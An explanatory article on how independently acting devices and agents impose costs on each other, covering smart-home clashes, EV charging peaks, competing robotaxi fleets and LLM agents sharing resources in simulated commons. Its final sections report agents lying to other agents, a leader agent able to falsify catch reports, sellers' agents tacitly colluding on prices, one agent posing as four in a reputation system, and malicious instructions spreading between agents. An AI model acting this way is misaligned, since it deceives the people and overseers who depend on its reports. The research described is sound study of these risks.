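IoTMediator takes the second approach, a central controller. It runs on a small computer in the home, and all commands and sensor reports pass through it. When it detects a clash, it offers the user several solutions specific to that clash. For the front door, the user could choose to relock it 30 seconds after a late arrival.

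The researchers compared IoTMediator with two earlier systems that applied policies written in advance. Each earlier system handled one of the eleven combinations properly, while IoTMediator handled all eleven. The comparison favours IoTMediator because a solution counted as proper only if it matched the user's preference, and IoTMediator let users choose the solution. The result still shows how badly one set of policies fits different homes. IoTMediator adds a delay of 0.5 to 0.7 seconds, which is noticeable for a light switch but not for a heater.

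A central controller works only if every command goes through it. Amazon, Google and Samsung each offer a platform that could serve as the controller, but the flat in the study used four platforms at once. Four controllers have the same problem as four devices, because each receives only some of the commands.

Negotiation could work without a single controller, and it addresses the question that the other remedies leave to whoever sets them up. But people, or the assistants acting for them, can gain by exaggerating. Suppose Anna wants a room at 23°C, Ben wants 21°C, and the thermostat averages their requests. If both are honest, they get 22°C. Anna can get 23°C by asking for 25°C, Ben can then bring it back to 21°C by asking for 17°C, and so on until one of them reaches the end of the dial. If the dial runs from 15 to 27°C, Anna ends up asking for 27°C and Ben for 15°C, which sets the room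 to 21°C. Ben gets the temperature he wanted only because it is the middle of the dial.

With three people, the thermostat could use the middle request instead of the average. If they want 19, 21 and 23°C, the room is set to 21°C. The person who prefers 23°C gains nothing by asking for 27°C, because the middle request is still 21°C. Such rules remove the reason to exaggerate in simple cases, but temperature in a home also has to be balanced against noise, fresh air and the electricity bill, and there is no single middle request across all four. Shared buildings where software agents act for different tenants have the same problem on a larger scale.

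### Ten thousand chargers and one cheap hour

Devices in different homes also share an environment, because they draw on the same power grid. Many electricity suppliers charge less at night to move demand away from the evening peak. Owners then set their electric cars to charge when the cheap period starts, which may create a new peak in demand. When many devices switch on together because they follow the same signal or schedule, it is called load synchronisation.

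Suppose 10,000 cars each need three hours at a 7-kilowatt charger, and electricity is cheap from midnight to 6 am. If all of them start at midnight, they draw 70 megawatts until 3 am and nothing afterwards. If half start at midnight and half at 3 am, they draw 35 megawatts until 6 am. Either way, every owner pays the same and has a full battery by 6 am.

The cheap night rate can therefore raise the chargers' peak load. If the same drivers plugged in when they got home, at times spread evenly between 5 and 11 pm, at most half of the cars would be charging at once, and the load would never exceed 35 megawatts. The night rate usefully moves charging away from the hours when people cook and watch television, but it also doubles the chargers' peak. Whether the grid is better off depends on how much spare capacity it has at midnight, and a single street may have proportionally less than the country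 as a whole.

Owners have little reason to prevent this. Someone who charges at 3 am instead of midnight saves no money and has a flat battery if there is an emergency at 2 am. Waiting benefits the grid and everyone who pays for it, so the benefit is an externality, like the time a driver saves others by avoiding a crowded road.

### Why a random delay does not lower the peak

Britain's 2021 regulations for smart charge points require a random delay when charging starts, by default up to ten minutes. In the example, this delay would spread the 70-megawatt increase over ten minutes, at about 7 megawatts a minute, which would give power stations time to respond. The peak would still be 70 megawatts, because all 10,000 cars would be charging by ten past twelve.

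A longer random delay does not help as much as one might expect.

| Charging plan | What happens at midnight | Highest load |
|---|---|---|
| All start at midnight | Load jumps by 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Random start within ten minutes | Load climbs by 7 MW a minute | 70 MW, from 0:10 to 3:00 |
| Random start between midnight and 3 am | Load climbs by 0.4 MW a minute | 70 MW, at 3:00 |
| Half start at midnight, half at 3 am | Load jumps by 35 MW | 35 MW |
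| All charge at half power for six hours | Load jumps by 35 MW | 35 MW |

The third row is correct even though the starting times are spread over half the night, because any unbroken three-hour charge between midnight and six is running around 3 am. Cars that start at 1 am and at 2:30 am are both charging then. Only cars that start or finish at exactly 3 am avoid the overlap.

Random choice can still spread the load evenly if the starting times are chosen well. If each charger picks midnight or 3 am with equal probability, about 5,000 will choose each. The usual deviation is around 50 cars, so the load almost always stays within 1 megawatt of the ideal 35. The chargers don't need to exchange messages or know how many others there are, but they must all use the same two starting times, so every maker would have to adopt the convention. Real cars also need different amounts of energy, so the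 load would be less even in practice.

Slower charging also solves the problem without communication, as the last row shows, but every car then needs the whole night to charge. An owner who leaves at 4 a.m. misses a third of the charge.

### Thermostats and morning heat

Thermostats can synchronise without any price signal. In 10,000 homes with electric heat pumps of 3 kilowatts, each pump might run for a third of the time on a cold day. The pumps start and stop at different moments, so together they draw about 10 megawatts. If every home's thermostat lowers the temperature overnight and raises it at 6 am, all the pumps start at once and run without a break until their houses are warm, and the load rises to 30 megawatts.

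Each household uses less energy over the night than it would at a constant temperature. But the grid has to be large enough for the half hour of highest demand, and demand in that half hour has tripled. A manufacturer can cause this unintentionally by shipping a popular product with a default schedule that most buyers never change. Random delays work better here than with the cars if the houses warm up quickly. If each house takes half an hour to warm up and start times are spread over two hours, at most about a quarter of the houses are warming up at once.

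These calculations show how synchronisation works, but the size of the effect depends on how many homes share a schedule and what else is drawing power at the time. Hou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Machina Economicus*, expect electric cars to contribute significantly to future peaks in small local grids, and warn that independent AI systems may learn synchronised strategies that leave everyone worse off. Their paper reviews possible designs and has no measurements from a real grid. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, describe a similar danger in which software that trades electricity behaves like a herd, but their constructed scenario cannot show how likely this is.

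### Prices and rival suppliers

Raising the midnight price to reduce a midnight peak may only move the peak to one o'clock if all the chargers then switch to the cheapest hour. Similarly, drivers who follow the same app can move the crowding from one road to the other.

Hou and colleagues say that paying customers to shift their electricity demand is the most cost-effective and reliable way to smooth it, but they argue that schemes that only react to prices or control signals will not be enough. The two claims are compatible because a price can persuade customers to shift their demand without preventing them from all shifting to the same hours.

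A supplier can give its customers cheap rates at different times. In the example, half could have a low rate from midnight to three and the other half from three to six, and the load would stay at 35 megawatts. If there were two suppliers with 5,000 cars each, and the first divided its customers evenly while the second started all of its cars at midnight, the load would be 52.5 megawatts until three and 17.5 afterwards. The first supplier could restore the balance by moving all of its cars to the later period, but only if it knew what the second had planned.

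## Rival companies routing their own fleets, 2021 to 2026

A company that runs a fleet of cars can spread traffic across roads in a way that separate drivers cannot, much as an electricity supplier can spread load by setting the charging hours of thousands of cars. A route planner is a company or program that chooses routes for many vehicles at once. Like a single driver, it ignores the delays it causes to other people's vehicles, but it does count the delays it causes to its own.

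In *Bounding the Inefficiency of Route Control in Intelligent Transport Systems*, Roman and Turrini (2021) studied several such companies on the same roads, each trying to minimise its own vehicles' total travel time. Mathematicians call this type of game "atomic splittable" because each player controls a sizeable block of traffic and can split it between routes.

### From one company to many

On Pigou's two roads, independent drivers average an hour a trip, compared with 45 minutes at the social optimum.

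Suppose N companies each run an equal share, 1/N, of the traffic. One of them sends an amount y down the narrow road, and all of them together send Y. The narrow road then takes Y hours and the wide road 1 hour, so that company's cars spend

yY + (1/N − y)

hours on the road in total. Each car that the company moves from the wide road to the narrow one now takes Y hours instead of 1, but it also delays the company's other cars there, which adds y. The company therefore stops moving cars when

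Y + y = 1

The companies are identical, so Y = Ny. This gives y = 1/(N + 1) and Y = N/(N + 1). Putting this value of Y into the average trip, 1 − Y + Y², gives

(N² + N + 1) / (N + 1)²

| Equal companies | Share of traffic on the narrow road | Average trip, hours | Average trip, minutes | Ratio to the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 45.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 7/9 | 46.7 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 13/16 | 48.8 | 1.08 |
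| 4 | 4/5 | 21/25 | 50.4 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 111/121 | 55.0 | 1.22 |
| Very many | 1 | 1 | 60.0 | 1.33 |

A single company that routes every car reaches the social optimum even if it pursues only its own interest, because every car it delays is its own. With two companies, trips take less than two minutes longer than at that optimum. Each additional company brings traffic closer to the pattern that independent drivers produce, because a smaller company bears less of the delay it causes.

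The table leaves out human drivers. If half of the traffic is human drivers who take the quickest road and one company runs the other half, all the human drivers take the narrow road. The company sends half of its cars down the narrow road too and the rest down the wide one. The trip then takes human drivers 45 minutes and the company's passengers 52.5 minutes on average. If the company runs only a tenth of the traffic, human drivers take 57 minutes and its passengers average 58.5. A small fleet that minimises its total travel time therefore does little for congestion, and most of the benefit goes to other people.

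### Why passengers gain from choosing the smaller company

Rival companies are rarely the same size. Suppose one runs 80 per cent of the traffic on Pigou's roads and the other 20 per cent. The small company sends all of its cars down the narrow road. The large one sends half of its cars there and keeps the rest off it, because they would slow down too many of its other cars. The narrow road then carries 60 per cent of the traffic and takes 36 minutes. All of the small company's passengers travel in that time, while the large company's average 48 minutes.

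Passengers who care only about travel time would switch to the small company. As it grows, it too starts holding cars back, and the switching stops when the companies are equal in size. Roman and Turrini point out that this is also the worst outcome for traffic as a whole, with the average trip in this example lengthening from 45.6 to 46.7 minutes. Real passengers also care about the fare and the wait for a car. A large fleet can usually offer a shorter wait, which would work against this drift towards equal sizes.

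### A general limit that fails

The example is sound, but Roman and Turrini's wider claims are not. They derive a limit on the price of anarchy for any road network, which for two companies and straight-line delays is 28/27, or about 1.04. Pigou's roads exceed this limit when traffic is a third lower. Two equal companies then both send all their cars down the narrow road, and every trip takes 40 minutes. A single planner would put a quarter of the cars on the wide road and bring the average down to 37.5 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 16/15, or about 1.07, and the two companies do no better than independent drivers would.

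The derivation relies on Roughgarden's proof that two roads are the worst case, but that proof does not cover large fleets. Roman and Turrini also claim that the companies settle where the potential from Rosenthal's argument is lowest. On Pigou's roads, that potential is lowest when all traffic takes the narrow road, yet in their worked example two companies send a third of the traffic along the wide road.

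They also let learning programs route traffic on Braess's network, with one, two or three programs in charge, and the total travel time came close to their prediction. With straight-line delays, the calculation for that network is twice the one for Pigou's roads. The experiment therefore supports the table above but not the general limit.

### A toll for companies that already count some of the delay

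On any road, the ideal toll for an independent driver equals the delay the driver causes to everyone else. A company already counts the part of that delay that falls on its own y cars, so its toll should cover only the rest:

(Y − y) · t′(Y)

Here t′(Y) is the rate at which the travel time rises with traffic, which is 1 on Pigou's narrow road. At the optimum, half of the traffic uses that road, and each of N equal companies has 1/(2N) there. The toll is therefore

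½ · (1 − 1/N)

hours per car. A single company should pay nothing. Two equal companies should pay the equivalent of 15 minutes, four should pay 22.5, and very many small ones should pay the full 30 minutes that suits independent drivers.

If a city charged two companies a toll worth the full 30 minutes, the average trip would take 46.7 minutes, the same as with no toll. Each company would send only a sixth of all traffic down the narrow road, leaving it underused.

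The toll is harder to defend when the companies differ in size. If the companies with 80 and 20 per cent of the traffic each split their cars evenly, the correct toll is 6 minutes a car for the large company and 24 for the small one. Both companies pay the same total, although the large one has four times as many cars. A new competitor could fairly complain that the city was charging it four times the market leader's rate. The toll would also reward mergers, because the two companies would pay nothing if they merged.

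If passengers can override the route, the toll also has to be high enough to stop them from switching to the narrow road. The toll that keeps two equal companies at the optimum is worth 15 minutes, which is too low. At the optimum, a passenger sent down the wide road needs 60 minutes, while switching would take 30 minutes plus the toll, equivalent to 45 minutes even if the company passed the whole toll on.

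### Retaliation in place of a toll

Companies that meet on the same roads every day can also respond to what their rivals did yesterday. Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025), in *When Competition Helps*, argue that this reverses the conclusion about competition. On Pigou's roads, they show, several companies can sustain the social optimum in circumstances where one or two cannot. They set four conditions:

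1. No group of cars can gain by ignoring the routes its company assigns.
2. No company can gain by routing its fleet differently from the plan.
3. Traffic always returns to the social optimum in the end.
4. On no day does a company route its cars in a way that hurts every company, itself included.

The last condition excludes threats that nobody would want to carry out. Without it, each company could threaten to flood the narrow road for five days after any breach, and to flood it again if a rival failed to join in. Each company would then join in, and harm itself, only to avoid being punished for refusing.

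In Geffner and colleagues' plan, every company starts by splitting its cars evenly and rotating them so each car gets a turn on the narrow road. If too many cars turn up there, all the companies switch to the selfish routing in the table above for a number of days, then return to the even split. Further breaches add more days. The retaliation is believable because selfish routing is each company's best choice when the others do the same.

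The retaliation deters passengers from overriding their routes only if the narrow road becomes crowded enough. Let F be the share of traffic on that road during selfish routing. The road's travel time in hours is also F. A passenger who overrides the route every day spends F hours on each trip during the retaliation, compared with an average of 3/4 of an hour under the plan. Overriding therefore saves the passenger time in the long run if F is below 3/4 and adds time if F is above it. Geffner and colleagues prove that all four conditions can hold together if F is above 3/4, but not if F is below it.

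With two equal companies, F is 2/3. Passengers who always take the narrow road then travel for about 40 minutes during the retaliation, less than the 45 they would average by obeying. With four, F is 4/5 and their trip takes 48 minutes. Overriding once saves them at most 30 minutes and each day of retaliation adds at least 3, so the plan prescribes 12 days. Three equal companies are exactly at the threshold, but they pass because none of them sends its whole fleet down the narrow road while retaliating. They do have to match the length of the retaliation to the size of the breach.

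The plan always works if every company has less than a quarter of the traffic, and it never works if one company has more than half. For example, if one company had 60 per cent and many small companies shared the rest, the narrow road would carry 70 per cent of the traffic during the retaliation. A passenger who overrode the route would need only 42 minutes.

### Patience, observation and who chooses the route

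The case against two companies depends entirely on passengers being able to override their routes. If one of two equal companies breaks the even split, its cars save an average of 1.9 minutes that day. Selfish routing then adds 1.7 minutes a day to their trips, so two days of retaliation cancel the gain, and each company can deter the other from breaking the split. If passengers in driverless taxis cannot choose the route, two companies could sustain the optimum, and a single company would choose it anyway. Geffner and colleagues' claim that competition is essential therefore applies to private cars with an override, but much less to robotaxis.

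Patience matters because the gain from overriding comes at once and the losses come later. With four companies, a passenger who saves 30 minutes by overriding today loses about 3 minutes on each later trip. A visitor who will make the trip fewer than ten more times comes out ahead. The patience required in the proof can also depend on what has happened so far. After many breaches, months of retaliation may already be due. Another breach then only adds days at the end, which only very patient people would care about.

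Detecting departures from the plan is a bigger difficulty. In the model, the companies know exactly how much traffic should be on each road, and they notice any group of cars that departs from the plan. One car in a fleet of 10,000 changes the narrow road's share of traffic by a hundredth of a percentage point, far less than rain or a school holiday would. A single passenger who overrides the route therefore runs almost no risk of retaliation, and thousands of other passengers can reason the same way.

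If the companies react to smaller changes, they will also retaliate by mistake. Suppose four companies have one false alarm for every 20 normal days, and each alarm sets off 12 days of selfish routing. The average trip then takes 47 minutes, so false alarms alone cancel more than a third of the time cooperation had saved. Geffner and colleagues propose a milder response, in which the companies add only a little traffic to the narrow road and the offenders can make amends by taking the wide road for a while. This would waste less time, but each company would need to know which of its rivals' cars were responsible.

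All these thresholds apply to Pigou's two roads. Geffner and colleagues conjecture that similar thresholds exist for any network where selfish routing wastes time, but they have not proved it.

### Cars that learn their routes by trial and error

The calculations so far assume that companies know how traffic responds to their choices. Researchers at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków have used reinforcement learning to test what happens if driverless cars have to learn this. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and repeats those that earn a higher reward, in this case a shorter trip.

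*Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025) simulates 22 drivers choosing between two roads. The short road ends at a junction where its cars must give way to those coming from the long one. The average trip takes 53.1 seconds if everyone takes the short road, because nobody has to give way, and 65.9 seconds if everyone takes the long road. Both patterns are Nash equilibria. The simulation starts with human drivers, and once they have settled on one of the roads, 10 of them hand their route choice to a learning program.

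A single learning car soon copied the people around it. When several cars learned at once, each kept changing the conditions the others were learning, and some methods began to fail with as few as four cars. The researchers tried seven standard methods with 10 cars, starting from the good equilibrium. After about 8,000 simulated days, or nearly 22 years, five methods were still choosing routes almost at random, and the average trip across all drivers took 67 to 72 seconds. Only two related methods, IPPO and MAPPO, learned to take the short road, with final average trips of 57.4 and 54.0 seconds.

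Even IPPO and MAPPO failed when the human drivers could also change routes. While the self-driving cars were trying different routes, people began moving to the long road, and traffic shifted towards the worse equilibrium. The average trip then took 70.1 seconds with IPPO and 72.3 seconds with MAPPO.

Psarou and colleagues conclude that cars learning this way could disrupt a city for years, since no simulator reproduces human route choice well enough to train them safely in advance. The experiment is good evidence against letting many cars learn from scratch on public roads, but a company would have little reason to do that. It could copy the routes that drivers already take, which in this example are the best ones. The failure is also a failure to coordinate, since all 22 drivers would be better off on the short road. The experiment therefore doesn't test how companies with opposed interests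 would behave.

### What different goals do to a town

The cars' objective matters as well as their learning method. In *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics*, Akman, Psarou and colleagues (2025) simulated 1,200 drivers making the same trips every day on the street network of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. After 1,000 days, the researchers replaced 377 of the drivers with driverless cars. These cars learned for 3,000 days while the remaining drivers kept to their habits, and then everyone could adapt for another 2,000 days. The researchers ran the simulation with six objectives, giving all the driverless cars the same one each time.

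| What each driverless car tries to do | Time saved by driverless cars | Time saved by human drivers | Time saved by all traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten its own trip | 4.6% | −0.7% | 1.0% |
| Shorten its own trip and its group's | 4.3% | −0.7% | 0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and everyone's | 4.2% | −0.7% | 0.9% |
| Shorten its own trip and lengthen human drivers' | 4.6% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| Shorten everyone's trip | −23.1% | 0.3% | −7.1% |
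| Lengthen human drivers' trips | −36.3% | −5.4% | −15.1% |

The first four objectives gave nearly identical results. The driverless cars crowded onto the best routes and pushed some people onto worse ones. The harm to human drivers was small, about two seconds on a five-minute trip. Some of the driverless cars' time savings probably came from the way the researchers modelled people, who chose partly at random and, unlike the driverless cars, did not know which roads others had taken that day.

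Cars given the objective of shortening everyone's trip instead made traffic 7 per cent slower. Akman and colleagues take this as a sign that the objective is hard to learn in their set-up. One likely reason is that a single car's choice barely changes an average over hundreds of trips, so the car cannot learn from that average whether its choice helped. A city that required companies to program their cars for the common good would therefore have to check the effect on traffic.

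### A public benchmark

The same group then built a standard test that anyone can use, described in *URB* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025). It contains 29 real road networks, 28 of them from the region around Paris, with realistic patterns of trips. The first results cover three places with 222 to 1,035 drivers each. In each place, a fleet took control of 40 per cent of the cars and trained for 6,000 simulated days with one of four learning methods. The table gives the average trip for all traffic, including human drivers.

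| Place | Before the fleet, minutes | With the best learning method | With fleet cars on the road that is quickest when empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Arnoult | 3.15 | 3.20 | 3.15 |
| Provins | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.81 |
| Ingolstadt | 4.21 | 4.36 | 4.29 |

In all three places, the fleet made traffic slower than it had been with human drivers alone. Sending each fleet car down the road that would be quickest with no traffic beat every learning method. Akman and colleagues say one method, QMIX, outperformed people in St. Arnoult in two runs out of three, because the fleet's cars averaged 3.12 minutes. But the average for all traffic still went up, and they compared the fleet's cars with all drivers before the change, a group that made a different set of trips.

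The benchmark has only one fleet in each town, and its creators list the lack of competing companies as a gap. It is therefore still unknown whether rival learning fleets would do better or worse than a single fleet.

### Teaching cars to count the delay they cause

A possible remedy is to give each car a reward that it can trace to its own choice. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima*, rerun each simulated day once for every driverless car, leaving that car out. The difference in the other drivers' travel times is the delay that the car caused, and its reward becomes

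r = −(own travel time) − β · (delay caused to others)

where β sets the weight of other people's time. (The researchers also limit how much the delay to any single driver can count.) This is the toll on an independent driver in another form, except that the program takes it into account and nobody pays.

On the two-road network with 22 drivers, human drivers' trips averaged 64 to 70 seconds under three learning methods with selfish rewards. With the added term, the average fell to between 51 and 52 seconds, and the driverless cars saved time too. The term helped the cars find the best pattern for everyone, which on that network is also the best for each car, so none had to sacrifice anything.

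Results for the streets of St. Arnoult are much weaker. Ten of 111 drivers switched to driverless cars, which trained for 300 days. Total travel time for all 111 fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, or about 0.02 per cent. The total under selfish routing varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 16 seconds, so a 5-second difference could easily be chance. The ten driverless cars together saved 7 seconds, nearly all on one car's trip, and four of the ten became slower.

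Psarou and colleagues also argue that the new reward speeds up learning without changing where traffic settles. Their proof requires that a car that loses time by switching routes also slows the others. On Pigou's roads, a driver who moves to the wide road loses time, but everyone still on the narrow road gains. There the reward can bring traffic to the optimum only by changing the equilibrium, which it does by making some passengers' trips longer.

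A company with rivals would have little reason to accept that. The researchers also tested a version in which each car counts only the delay to other driverless cars. If one company owned all the driverless cars, this would be in its own interest, much like the routing of the companies in the first table. In St. Arnoult, this version saved the driverless cars about 4 seconds in total but added about 1 second to the total for all traffic.

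### Unpredictable routes as a way to win customers

Companies may also compete for drivers. In *Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (CAVs are connected autonomous vehicles), Jamróz, Gorczyca and Kucharski (2026) imagine a city where everyone owns a car that can drive itself. Each day, the owner either drives or hands the car to a company that picks the route. The companies receive tax money according to how many users they have, so each wants as many as possible.

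In the simulation, 200 drivers choose between two identical roads each day for 300 days. A road with q cars takes 5 · (1 + (q/100)²) minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 10-minute trip. Most people mind a minute in a self-driving car less than a minute at the wheel, counting it as about 0.7 minutes on average, but some dislike giving up control.

A company can win over reluctant drivers by making traffic unpredictable. Suppose it has 100 of the 200 drivers, and the other 100 divide evenly between the two roads. Each morning, the company picks a road at random and sends 20 of its cars there and 80 down the other. The emptier road has 70 cars and takes about 7.5 minutes, while the fuller one has 130 and takes about 13.5.

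People who drive themselves cannot know which road will be quick, so their trips average about 10.5 minutes. The company gives the quick road to its most reluctant customers, who now have a reason to stay. Its other customers spend 13.5 minutes in traffic, but each minute feels like 0.7 of a minute to them, so the trip feels like 9.4 minutes and they stay too. Independent driving has become less attractive, and the average trip for all 200 drivers has risen from 10 minutes to 11.4.

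When a single company competed only with independent driving, randomised routing won it more users than routing for the social optimum. When two companies competed, one that randomised its routes did slightly better than a rival that routed for the social optimum, but not necessarily better than a rival that also randomised. Companies also gained by promising trips in half the time possible. This advantage lasted for companies that randomised their routes, even though simulated customers lost trust in a company that broke its promises.

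Jamróz and colleagues propose paying companies partly based on the whole city's average travel time, and report that this makes randomised routing less profitable while preserving competition. The proposal addresses a problem with payment by market share alone, which rewards a company for making other people's trips worse. The size of the effect is uncertain because the simulated companies know exactly how each driver feels about self-driving cars, and randomised routing depends on that knowledge to decide who gets the quick road.

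Competing companies may not share the same roads. *Competition among Ride Service Providers with Autonomous Vehicles* (Ghosh and Berry, 2021) models two driverless taxi companies that set fares and position their cars, with no congestion. In a city with two busy districts and little travel between them, the companies sometimes took one district each if their fleets were small and demand was uneven. Each could then charge as much as a monopolist would. Together with the first table, this suggests that a district with a single fleet would have the best routing but the highest fares, while more companies would lower fares but send more cars onto the crowded roads.

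### Circling to avoid parking fees

A driverless car can also add to traffic while it waits for its owner. After dropping the owner off in a city centre, it can park, drive home or keep driving until the owner calls. Suppose parking costs $3 an hour and driving costs 10 cents a kilometre. Circling at 20 km/h would cost $2 an hour, so the car would circle because that is cheaper than parking.

Congestion makes it cheaper for an empty car to circle. As more cars circle, traffic slows, and each car covers less distance in an hour. At 5 km/h, an hour of circling costs only 50 cents. An empty car has no passengers to delay, so its owner saves money by sending it into the slowest streets, while people in other cars and buses lose time. Their delay is an externality, as it is on Pigou's narrow road, but here there is no driver whose own delay would normally limit the traffic.

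Cutting parking fees would remove the incentive, but it would also encourage more people to come by car. A charge per kilometre works poorly because the cars that do the most harm cover the least distance. Even if a charge doubled the cost of driving to 20 cents a kilometre, an hour at 5 km/h would cost $1, still far less than parking. An hourly charge for empty cars on the street would work better. In this example, $3 an hour would make parking cheaper than driving at any speed.

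A taxi company has more reason than a private owner to keep its idle cars off the road, since circling cars delay its cars carrying passengers. But as with route choice, it counts only the delay to its own fleet. If it runs a tenth of the traffic, it bears about a tenth of the delay, and its rivals and other road users bear the rest.

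## Software agents acting for different owners, 2024 to 2026

A driverless taxi affects its rivals mainly through where and when it drives. An agent built on a large language model has many more options, because it can plan its own steps towards its owner's goal, use other software and write to anyone who might help. For example, an agent told to get a tenant a warmer flat can quote the lease to the landlord's agent, offer to run the washing machine at night in return, or falsely claim that the tenant is ill.

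Software agents acting for different owners can reach compromises that simpler devices cannot, but they also have more ways to exploit each other. Their behaviour is hard to predict from their instructions, so researchers run them in simulations and measure how they behave.

### Five agents and one lake

Much of this research builds on GovSim, the resource-sharing test that Hammond and colleagues cite. Piatti, Jin and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month has four steps:

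1. Each agent privately decides how much to catch.
2. All the catches happen at once, and everyone learns who took what.
3. The agents discuss the results in ordinary language.
4. The remaining fish double in number, up to the limit of 100 tons.

If h is the stock at the start of the month and X is the total catch, the next month starts with

min(100, 2(h − X))

tons. The fishery collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons, and a run lasts at most 12 months. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely, or 120 tons over the year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and nobody catches anything more. Restraint therefore pays for everyone, but any one agent can catch more this month if the others hold back. Two other versions, with sheep on a pasture and factories polluting a river, use the same arithmetic.

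Each group consisted of five copies of one model. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4-turbo in 6, while most of the weaker models used up the resource in the first month or two.

When Piatti and colleagues prevented the four best models from holding discussions, overuse rose by about a fifth. They also asked models to choose a catch on their own, and none chose a sustainable amount more than 30 per cent of the time. Part of the problem was poor forecasting rather than greed. Adding one sentence that stated how much everyone could take before the stock shrank extended survival by four months on average.

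One test comes closer to an encounter with another company's agent. Four copies of GPT-4o fished together for three months before a fifth agent joined, which was told to maximise its own profit and did not know what the others had agreed. Groups survived in 5 of 15 runs, compared with 8 without the newcomer, and the average catch over the year fell from 66 to 35 tons. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

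### Groups that mix models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, put different developers' models in the same lake. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, survived all 12 months when it played with copies of itself. Copies of OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons each and emptied the lake in the first month. The third column of the table assumes that each agent's first catch in a mixed group is the same as among copies of itself, 10 tons for DeepSeek-V3 and 20 for GPT-4o-mini.

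| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Expected stock after one month, tons | Average months survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 80 | 12.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 60 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 1.3 |

The smaller model usually agreed to cut its catch once the others explained the problem, but the first harvest comes before the first discussion, so a sensible agreement may come too late. Taking 10 tons each is sustainable from a full lake but would empty one holding 40 tons. A model's good results with copies of itself also did not predict good results with other models. Groups made up only of GPT-4-turbo survived every run, but groups of four GPT-4-turbo agents and one GPT-4o-mini lasted less than four months on average. Curvo and colleagues ran only a few simulations of each mixture, and all these models are now old.

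*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from five developers in a different game, with no discussion between players. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, everyone loses it with probability p. A fair share is 2 units per round, because the group reaches the target exactly if every player puts in that amount.

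Six copies of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target. When one copy of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. If p is 0.9, a player who makes the group fail by withholding the last contribution has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 22 units, an average of 2.2, whereas contributing would have left it with 20. The failure therefore hurt Qwen too, and one extra contribution from any other player would have prevented it.

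xAI's Grok 4.20 made the opposite mistake. It paid in nearly everything it had, even after the pool was full. One Grok agent could rescue a group of five Qwen agents, but several other models paid less when they played with Grok.

Most of the models barely changed their payments as p changed, and four of the five paid even when p was zero and the money could achieve nothing. Cooperation among copies may therefore be a habit that happens to suit the game, and a different partner or risk can expose it. Huynh and colleagues used cheaper models of the kind a company might run in large numbers. They did not show the models the pool's total, so some late payments may be due to arithmetic errors.

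How readily an agent cooperates seems to depend a good deal on which company built it. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and finds that the developer explains more of the variation than a model's size or generation.

Owners will tend to copy whichever agent earns most, which could change the mix of agents in use. In Huynh and colleagues' game, the agent that pays least keeps the most within its group. When the modelled owners compared agents only within one group of six, Qwen spread and groups failed more often. When owners compared 30 agents that met in random groups of six, Gemini spread instead if the risk was moderate or high. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), however, reports that when the groups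 themselves were large, copying the best earner tended to produce poor results for everyone.

### Agents that elect leaders and write laws

Later versions of GovSim let the agents govern themselves. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), candidates proposed a fishing policy each round and the other agents voted. Groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders, although each agent still chose its own catch. But only the leader saw the true catches, and it could lie when reporting them to the group.

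Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let agents write binding laws as short computer programs. Each of five agents needed 7 units of fish a round to avoid starving. When fish were plentiful, no agent starved in 30 of 40 runs with lawmaking, compared with 21 of 40 without it. The difference is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

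Lawmaking hardly helped when resources were scarce. The lake could eventually supply only 28 units a round, while five agents needed 35, and just 1 run in 40 ended without starvation. Four agents need exactly 28 units, so removing one agent early could have saved the rest. The agents often drafted laws to do this but almost always voted them down. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units at the start raised the number of runs without starvation to 11, nearly all of them with all five agents still in the group.

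The votes also depended on how a law was presented. Rehm put the same removal law to the agents in several forms. They approved it 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent who would have to leave at once, and 55 per cent of the time when the removal would happen in a later round. An owner who relies on an agent to vote in a building or a market therefore risks having it approve proposals whose harms come later.

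### When nobody governs all the agents

Companies are starting to let their agents deal with their customers' and suppliers' agents. The Australian AI Safety Institute commissioned Gradient Institute to study the dangers. The resulting study, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), describes four types of failure.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Miscoordination | An agent misreads a message or hands over work wrongly |
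| Propagation | An error, a false belief or a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent |
| Clashing incentives | Two sellers' agents keep matching each other's $1 price rises, though nobody told them to collude |
| Damage to shared infrastructure | One agent poses as four and has them vouch for each other in a reputation system |

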